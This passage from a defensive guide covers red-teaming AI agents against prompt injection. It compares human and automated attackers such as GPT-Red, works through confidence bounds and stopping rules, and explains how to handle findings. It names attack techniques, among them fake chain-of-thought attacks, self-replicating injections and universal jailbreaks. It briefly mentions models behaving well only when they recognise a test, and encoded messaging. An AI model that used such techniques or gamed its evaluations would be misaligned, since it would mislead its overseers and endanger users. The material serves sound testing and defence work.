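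The crowd had an advantage because many people tried each scenario, while the program ran only once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success, at least one of three runs would succeed 97% of the time. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help considerably because their results varied widely between runs. The gain would be smaller if the program failed on the same few scenarios every time.

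In other respects, the program had the advantage. It had access to a filter's confidence that its text was an attack, while contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The prizes may also have distracted contestants from trying new scenarios. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, so they could gain by shortening an attack that already worked.

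Success rates from such contests can be a poor measure of how well a defence works. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference more likely arose because the two versions attracted different contestants, or because people had more practice by the time they attacked one of them.

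### GPT-Red and the human contestants

The most striking result in favour of automation came in July 2026, when Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red.

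The 13% is probably not the share of scenarios that the contestants together broke. For later tests, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, including 109 that had beaten GPT-5.1. People must therefore have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison in terms of average attack success, so the 13% may be how often a typical human attack worked. OpenAI's copy may also have used different settings or only some of the scenarios.

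GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.1 and revise them before submitting one. The contestants had been able to revise theirs too, but the comparison used only their finished attacks.

Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, the same task as GPT-Red. When GPT-5.5 had to write a single attack without access to the target, it did about as well as people. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still, so both feedback and training contributed to GPT-Red's lead. On ten separate data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier ones but stopped making progress on the harder ones.

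Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, because people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it misses. Their comparison couldn't test this, since they fixed the scenarios and the attacker's goals in advance.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how differently the three studies were set up.

| Study | Success rates | One person or a crowd | Average or best | Attempts | Who the people were | Automated attacker | Date | Target |
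|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | Automated 69.5%, manual 47.6% | Individuals | Average | As many as each user chose | Volunteers who chose whether to automate | Users' own scripts | 2024–25 | Puzzles with hidden codes, on various models |
| Nasr and colleagues | Program 69%, best person 75%, crowd 100% | Both | Best | Up to 800 for the program, as many as people chose | Contestants competing for prizes | Search led by an untrained model | 2025 | Office agents, most with defences |
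| Wallace and colleagues | GPT-Red 84%, people 13% | Attacks from a crowd | Probably average | GPT-Red could revise, while the human attacks were fixed | Contestants competing for prizes | Model trained to attack | Human attacks from 2025, GPT-Red from 2026 | GPT-5.1 |

The way a study counts people can change the result completely. Suppose N people attack a scenario and s of them break it. The chance that a randomly chosen team of k people would include at least one who broke it is

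1 − C(N − s, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If five people out of 100 break the scenario, a randomly chosen person has a 5% chance of being one of them, a team of ten has a 42% chance of including one, and the whole crowd has a 100% success rate. A program that succeeded half the time would look ten times as good as people in one report and half as good in another.

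Automated attackers have also improved. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues' search program was slightly behind the best individual human. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 could match the average human attack in a single try, and GPT-Red was far ahead. But the studies differ in too many other ways for their results to show how much attackers improved. None of them tested people and a trained attacker on the same model under the same conditions.

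### A fair test

A team that wanted to compare people with a program on its own product could do so as follows.

1. Use the same targets. Both sides attack the same version of the office assistant, with the same settings. The team assigns people to scenarios at random, so that nobody can avoid the hard ones, and varies the order, so that practice doesn't favour one scenario.
2. Use the same threat model. Both sides may change only the body of an incoming email, for example. They know the same things about the defences and see the same feedback after each attempt.
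3. Use the same success rule. The team defines failure beforehand, and whoever confirms the findings doesn't know which side produced them. Each successful attack then runs several more times, because an attack that worked once may not work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had beaten, many failed.
4. State the budgets. Attempts alone are a poor measure, because a program can make hundreds while a person is thinking about one. The team should also limit money or working hours, and report how success grows as the budget does.
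5. Treat teams and repeated runs alike. If the report gives the success rate for ten people working separately, it should also give the rate for several independent runs of the program.
6. Report cost and the number of distinct techniques alongside the success rate. Someone who can't tell which side found an attack should group the attacks by how they work, not by their wording.

Comparing cost per failure can lead a company to the wrong decision. Suppose testers cost $8,000 and find six failures using five techniques, while a search costs $500 and finds 40 failures using three techniques, one of which the testers also found. Each failure costs about $1,333 to find by hand and $12.50 by search, but if the company stopped paying testers, it would miss four of the seven techniques. A better comparison is how much another $500 of search or another day of testing would add to what the company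 already knows.

Even this test would favour the program in one respect, because it specifies the harms in advance and neither side gets credit for noticing an unlisted problem. A separate day of open-ended testing could cover such problems, with a reviewer assessing what each side reports.

### What people still do better

People have to define new harms, because an automated search needs a specified target. For example, OpenAI found self-replicating injections with GPT-Red only after making replication a goal. Ahmad and colleagues explain that outside experts contribute knowledge of medicine, law or local politics that a developer may lack.

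Human red-teamers' advantage in deciding which harms to look for has weakened in 2026. In *CONTRA* and AutoElicit, language models proposed the harms, so a program can now produce a useful first list for an AI office assistant. The list may still miss harms specific to the business, such as sending one client's prices to another.

People can also notice failures that they weren't looking for. One example is GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices, which a search that scored only forbidden content would probably have missed. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode messages in formats such as Base64, which prompted OpenAI to study whether models could use such codes to communicate.

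Programs have become more inventive in pursuing goals that people set. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies in their program's attacks. GPT-Red's predecessor later came up with fake chain-of-thought attacks without learning of them from people. Contestants also used this technique, which had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified in their contest. We can therefore no longer assume that new techniques will come from people. The evidence that programs can recognise an entirely unexpected kind of harm is much weaker.

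Human judgement remains important for assessing severity. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, automatic scoring sometimes failed, so human judges decided appeals. Wallace and colleagues later replayed human attacks from the Arena contest on GPT-5.6, and a person who checked the only apparent success found that it was a grading error.

Automated judges now need less help with actions that leave clear evidence. Reviewers of *CONTRA*'s results found only three errors in 200 verdicts. Human reviewers can struggle too, because judging a more capable model's output may take more expertise. A program can confirm that the office assistant deleted a contract, but someone who knows the business has to judge how much that matters.

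### What programs do better

Automated search can continue through repeated failures without getting bored. On one Crucible challenge, an automated session failed 613 times before it obtained information from a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues think a person would have abandoned the approach after dozens of failures.

A program can also produce variations quickly, though mode collapse may make them less varied than they look. Crowds have a milder version of this problem, because having many contestants doesn't guarantee many different ideas. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote 63 successful attacks from a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

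Retesting is the clearest case for automation. Dziemian and colleagues reran up to 2,679 successful attacks on each of 15 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. A team that wants a small set of attacks for regular retesting should therefore include some that worked on the most resistant system it can break.

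Sets of recorded human attacks have become less informative as models have improved. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the set that OpenAI replayed, but it did not resist Yin and colleagues' trained attacker. Such sets are now mainly useful for checking that a repair still works.

### Combining people and programs

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people look for promising ideas and that programs then explore them systematically. Their success rates don't directly support this. Users who combined manual and automated sessions on a challenge solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who only automated. The difference doesn't show that combining the two is harmful, since someone whose first script works has no reason to try anything else. The better argument for a mixed approach is that people and programs are good at different parts of the job.

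OpenAI's testing of DALL·E 3 shows one way to divide the work between people and automation. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers first explored the system freely and found gaps, such as ways to obtain sexual images. OpenAI gave GPT-4 their prompts as examples to generate many more, then used the larger set to check automatically whether the language model that passed requests to DALL·E 3 refused or adequately rewrote the bad ones. OpenAI has since used GPT-Red similarly, asking it to find variations of an attack that a person devised.

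People and programs can also work on the same target in parallel. In an update on its work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The institute had used both manual and automated methods to find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on many different requests). OpenAI used these jailbreaks to improve its monitoring system and measure the improvement. Other reports led it to change its products, correct its policy enforcement or retrain classifiers.

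The makers of the office assistant could work on a smaller scale:

1. Two or three people with different backgrounds spend a day using and attacking the assistant without a fixed list of harms. They write down anything that worries them, including failures that involve no attacker.
2. The team decides which findings count as failures and turns each one into a scenario with a written rule. A model suggests further harms from the list of tools, and a person removes the implausible ones.
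3. A search varies the attacks and settings in each scenario, using the testers' successes as starting points. Some runs start from scratch, so that the search doesn't merely produce new versions of what people have already found.
4. A person reads the flagged runs, rates their severity and groups them by technique.
5. A program does the retesting after each repair, including the search for new attacks.
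6. The testers return when the assistant gets a new tool or a new kind of input, such as images. They should spend most of their time where the search has few scenarios or where its judge is unreliable.

The team should also record whether automated search or manual red-teaming found each failure, and how long it took. After a few rounds, these figures from its own product will be a better guide to dividing the next budget than the results of a contest on somebody else's model.

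## Deciding when to stop and what a clean result shows

When the red team stops finding failures or runs out of money, someone has to decide whether the office assistant is ready for customers. To interpret a report that no attack succeeded, that person needs to know who attacked, how many times they tried and which version of the assistant they faced.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the red side makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of working, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below 1%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same limit.

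The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But a low rate per attempt offers little protection if an attacker can try many times. For example, OpenAI reports a 0.05% success rate for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

The table gives the highest rate compatible with a clean result, and what that rate would mean if an attacker made 1,000 attempts.

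| Clean trials | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 78% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 58,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

These figures hold only if the judge catches every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean trials rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

Clean results before and after a repair also can't show that the repair helped. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small model that sometimes wrote insecure code for comparing passwords or other secrets. In 2,000 runs each, the original model and a version trained to avoid the fault typically produced no failures. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had made the fault rarer.

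### Attempts that succeed or fail together

Attempts in a real search are rarely independent. If the 300 attempts are 30 rewordings of each of ten techniques, and all the rewordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%. Likewise, 300 attempts spread over 30 scenarios give little evidence about scenarios the team didn't try.

Some scenarios are also much easier to break than others, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than the simple formula predicts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so some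 scenarios evidently resisted nearly every attempt.

A more recent model showed the same pattern. According to VentureBeat, a prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% after 24 attempts.

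Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences. They assume that each harmful request has its own chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If an attacker breaks a share ASRₙ of requests within n attempts, the predicted share for a larger number N is

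1 − (1 − ASRₙ) · (n/N)^α

where α is smaller when more of the requests are almost unbreakable. If 40% of requests fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts that 70% will fail within 1,000. With α at 0.1, it predicts only 52%. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

This method needs some successes to estimate α, so it can't turn a clean result into a forecast. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't learn between attempts. Feng and colleagues' results still show why a team shouldn't choose its attacker based on single attempts. One attack method did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

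### Why an adaptive attacker voids the bound

The 1% bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. An attacker who studies the assistant and revises after each failure is making a different kind of attempt, which may succeed far more often. Some defences were tested before Nasr and colleagues broke them, and those tests may have measured the old attacks correctly, but they did not bound how often new attacks could succeed.

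In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack on its agent worked 11% of the time. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tried them on other office tasks, the strongest worked 81% of the time.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a guided search can reveal where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is in ordinary use. The search's success rate depends on how strongly the search was steered toward failures.

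Even thousands of failed attacks don't rule out a successful one. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts and warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. He advises against putting a system into production if a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. This is a reason to have the office assistant's software enforce approval for permanent deletion, whatever the tests find.

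### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The statistics work better for failures that occur without an attacker, because a team can test a random sample of ordinary use. Even then, a product with a million users will encounter cases that a sample of 1,000 did not include.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the riskiest of those cases will be. They measure the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, even if it is tiny, and then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. If the highest probability is 10⁻ᵏ, k tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

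Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer (k = 6), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (k = 4). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by two-thirds. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then have a k of about 1.8, or a chance of about one in 60.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasting method assumes that the test queries resemble those the product will receive and that nobody adapts their queries to the model's replies. The forecasts also depend heavily on chance, because they use only the ten riskiest queries.

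Reichherzer and colleagues instead estimate how often one specified failure occurs. They compare the original model with its safer version, then exaggerate the difference in the unsafe direction until failures become common. They use the change in those failures' probabilities to extrapolate back to the real models. For instance, one exaggerated version failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, or 12%. If the rate fell by a factor of e^1.5 per step and the original model were 4.5 steps away, its failure rate would be 0.12 · e^(−6.75), about one in 7,000.

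In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. About 1,000 labelled runs were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000. However, the method needs both models' probabilities for every possible next token. A developer has these, but the company behind the office assistant probably doesn't.

### Choosing a stopping rule

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of attempts. This makes results comparable across versions, but a clean result may mean only that the attacker was weak or unlucky. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), AI models repeatedly attacked a target with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 56%.

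A team can plant a weakness to test whether the red side finds it. An attacker as unreliable as GPT-4o-mini would miss it in 44% of runs, but four independent runs would all miss it only 4% of the time.

The team also has to set the budget before seeing any results. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of runs, and the blue side makes ten repairs that do nothing. If the team makes 300 new runs after each repair and stops at the first clean set, it has about a 40% chance of declaring success.

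Another rule is to stop when several rounds have produced no new technique. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a more precise version from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to find. The number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations, estimates the chance that the next observation is of a new type. If 40 successful attacks use seven techniques, three of which appear only once, the chance that the next success uses a new technique is about 3/40, or 7.5%.

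Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that the estimate's meaning depends on who or what supplies the observations. When they come from a program, the estimate applies only to what that program would find next. But if employees try the office assistant in 400 ordinary sessions and six kinds of failure each occur once, the estimated risk that a similar employee's next session will reveal a new kind of failure is 6/400, or 1.5%.

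The estimate is conservative only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative upper bound. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 observations, the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in just 57% of samples. A team should therefore leave a margin.

Guided searches get better at finding things as they go. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this makes the usual estimates substantially understate the remaining risk, so a tester might need to continue for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The usual estimates can also be too high. Lee and Böhme, in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that a tester using the usual estimate would spend seven times longer before stopping than one using their improved estimate.

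The attacker may also stop producing new techniques because of mode collapse. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs. Over 12 rounds, the variety of attacks on the same request fell by 37% to 39%, while the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by at least 58 percentage points. The measure compares the attacks' overall meaning, so it may not reflect how many techniques the attacker used. Still, a team that sees no new techniques should try a different attacker, or ban the most common technique, before it stops.

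Stable scores are even easier to misread, because the overall rate of unsafe replies can hold steady while more prompts turn out to be capable of producing one. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested 5,694 prompts on a small Qwen model. The share of unsafe replies was 7.50% with five replies per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts that looked safe after five replies, 16% failed in the longer test.

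Some of those new failures may be false alarms, since a person who checked a sample agreed with only 81% of the judge's alarms. But the average would have stayed the same either way, so the team couldn't have used it to judge whether it had found most of the weak points.

Extra runs reveal more failures on some prompts than on others. A model trained on the results of the first five replies picked out the 10% of apparently safe prompts most likely to fail, and these contained 25% of the hidden failures. The office assistant's team could similarly use its remaining runs on scenarios that resemble known failures.

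None of these rules is enough on its own. A reasonable policy would be to set a minimum budget in advance, continue past it while new techniques or newly failing scenarios keep appearing, and then base the decision on a separate final test.

### The final retest

The blue side's repairs fit the attacks and tasks it has seen, so the final test has to use others. GPT-5.6, for instance, resisted GPT-Red much better than it resisted Yin and colleagues' attacker, which had played no part in its training. A fair retest for the office assistant would go as follows:

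1. Before the exercise begins, the team sets aside some scenarios and ordinary tasks. The blue side never sees them or any results from them.
2. At least two attackers take part whose attacks played no role in the repairs. He and colleagues distinguish attackers who know how the defence works from attackers who revise their attempts after each reply. At least one attacker should do both.
3. The team fixes the number of attempts per scenario to suit the threat model.
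4. It reports benign utility, which is how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes without an attack, alongside the attack success rate. It also reports how many tasks the assistant completes during attacks.
5. It uses the test once. If the blue side makes another repair after seeing the results, the next retest needs new scenarios.

The test of ordinary work also needs to be large enough to detect small losses. If the assistant completes about 90% of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a loss of two points could easily go unnoticed. Giving the old and new versions the same tasks makes the comparison more precise.

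An acceptable report might state that two unfamiliar attackers failed to break any of 300 unseen scenarios, with up to 100 attempts each per scenario, and that the assistant completed 178 of 200 ordinary tasks, down from 180 before the repairs. If the scenarios are a random sample, the attack result suggests that these attackers could break at most 1% of similar scenarios with the same effort, but it doesn't show that the assistant is immune to prompt injection.

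Published results need the same careful reading. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attacks on the same model succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

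### From the simulation to the live system

Attacks developed in a simulation can work on the real system. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of the vending-machine agent that Andon Labs had built, then met all three of its goals on the live agent. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent but not full knowledge of the underlying model or software. GPT-Red could also observe the simulated copy's tool calls. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and testing of new safeguards was still under way when it announced the result in July 2026.

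Blocking anyone who makes many failed attempts would have given little protection, because GPT-Red had practised elsewhere. An attacker could likewise buy a subscription to the office assistant and practise on a private account.

Three goals on one agent are too few to show how often such attacks transfer. Even if the goals were independent, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. But CAISI also found that attacks developed on office tasks worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need a close copy of the target.

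A clean simulation is weaker evidence than a successful attack, because the live system may have weaknesses that the copy lacks. The office assistant's simulated inbox might leave out attachments, months of accumulated memories or a permission that someone forgot to remove. Results also depend on how people use the model. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that in the graphical interface it had succeeded 57.1% of the time by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards.

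Before release, the team should repeat part of the final test on the deployed software, using dummy accounts and invented data. It can then give the assistant to a few customers, with permanent deletion switched off, and compare the logs with the test results.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has urged NIST to support methods for dealing with this "evaluation awareness" in agents. Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence from a clean result. If a model recognises 90% of 300 trials as tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only the other 30 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%.

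Realistic names, dates and message histories make it harder for the assistant to recognise a test. The team can also compare the assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. If it asks for confirmation before 95% of deletions in tests but only 70% in live use, the tests probably overstate its safety, though the live tasks may differ from the test tasks.

### Handling the findings

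The team should first rerun each successful attack from the same starting state. A few failed reruns don't prove the finding was false, because an attack that works 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. The team would need 14 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing such an attack work again.

*The Great Pretender* distinguishes between counting an attack as successful if any attempt works and counting it only if every attempt does. The stricter rule identifies dependable attacks, but failing it is a bad reason to dismiss an attack, since one that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten of ten attempts.

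After confirming the findings, the team groups them by technique so the blue side can fix the common cause instead of blocking one wording at a time. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends measuring how much the findings differ from known attacks and having experts check a sample for false alarms.

The urgency of a failure depends on the damage it does as well as how often it occurs. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate didn't reflect these differences. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and very damaging, so it would rank among the most urgent failures. The office assistant's team might rank a rare leak of client contracts above a common failure that adds unwanted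 calendar entries.

Some findings concern other people's products. The team should report a weakness in the model to its developer and a faulty permission check to the company that makes the tool. Customers already using the affected version need to know how to protect themselves. Reports to the public can describe the technique without including a working attack. Tava, for example, published numerical summaries but kept the attacks, the harmful answers and the trained attacker private.

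The team then adds each confirmed attack to the regression tests, along with the ordinary tasks. An attack that worked 20% of the time also needs at least 14 runs here, because with fewer it could fail every time by chance and appear fixed. The team reruns these tests after any change to the model, system prompt, tools, permissions or skills, and searches for new attacks again after a major change. The upgraded model in CAISI's agent resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor but was still vulnerable to new ones.

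A model developer's own results can't replace these tests. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on its claude.ai website than through the API without a system prompt. Developers also report different kinds of test results. VentureBeat's comparison shows that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 against injections in four kinds of use and reported results for repeated attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks in one kind of use.

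### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No attack ever works | The attacker is weak or refuses the role, or the test is broken | Plant a known weakness, then try a stronger attacker |
| Attacks fail, but the assistant also completes fewer tasks | The repair blocks ordinary work (fake defence success) | Count the runs in which the assistant is both safe and useful |
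| The average score is stable | The same average hides newly failing scenarios | Count the scenarios that have failed at least once, and run the apparently safe ones more often |
| No new techniques appear | Mode collapse, or groups that are too broad | Change the attacker, ban its favourite technique and regroup a sample by hand |
| Saved attacks fail, but new ones work | The repairs fit only the attacks that the blue side saw | Retest with unfamiliar attackers and tasks |
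| A finding doesn't recur | The attack rarely works, the starting state has changed, or the judge was wrong | Restore the original state, rerun at least 14 times and read the log |
| The assistant is safe in simulation but fails in live use | The simulation lacks a real input or permission, or the model recognised the test | Replay the live failure in the simulation and look for the first difference |
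| An attack works in simulation but not in live use | A real barrier stops it, or the simulated tools are unrealistic | Identify the barrier and test whether every customer has it |
| Failures increase after an update | The new model or setting interacts badly with the rest of the configuration | Undo the changes one at a time and rerun the same tests |
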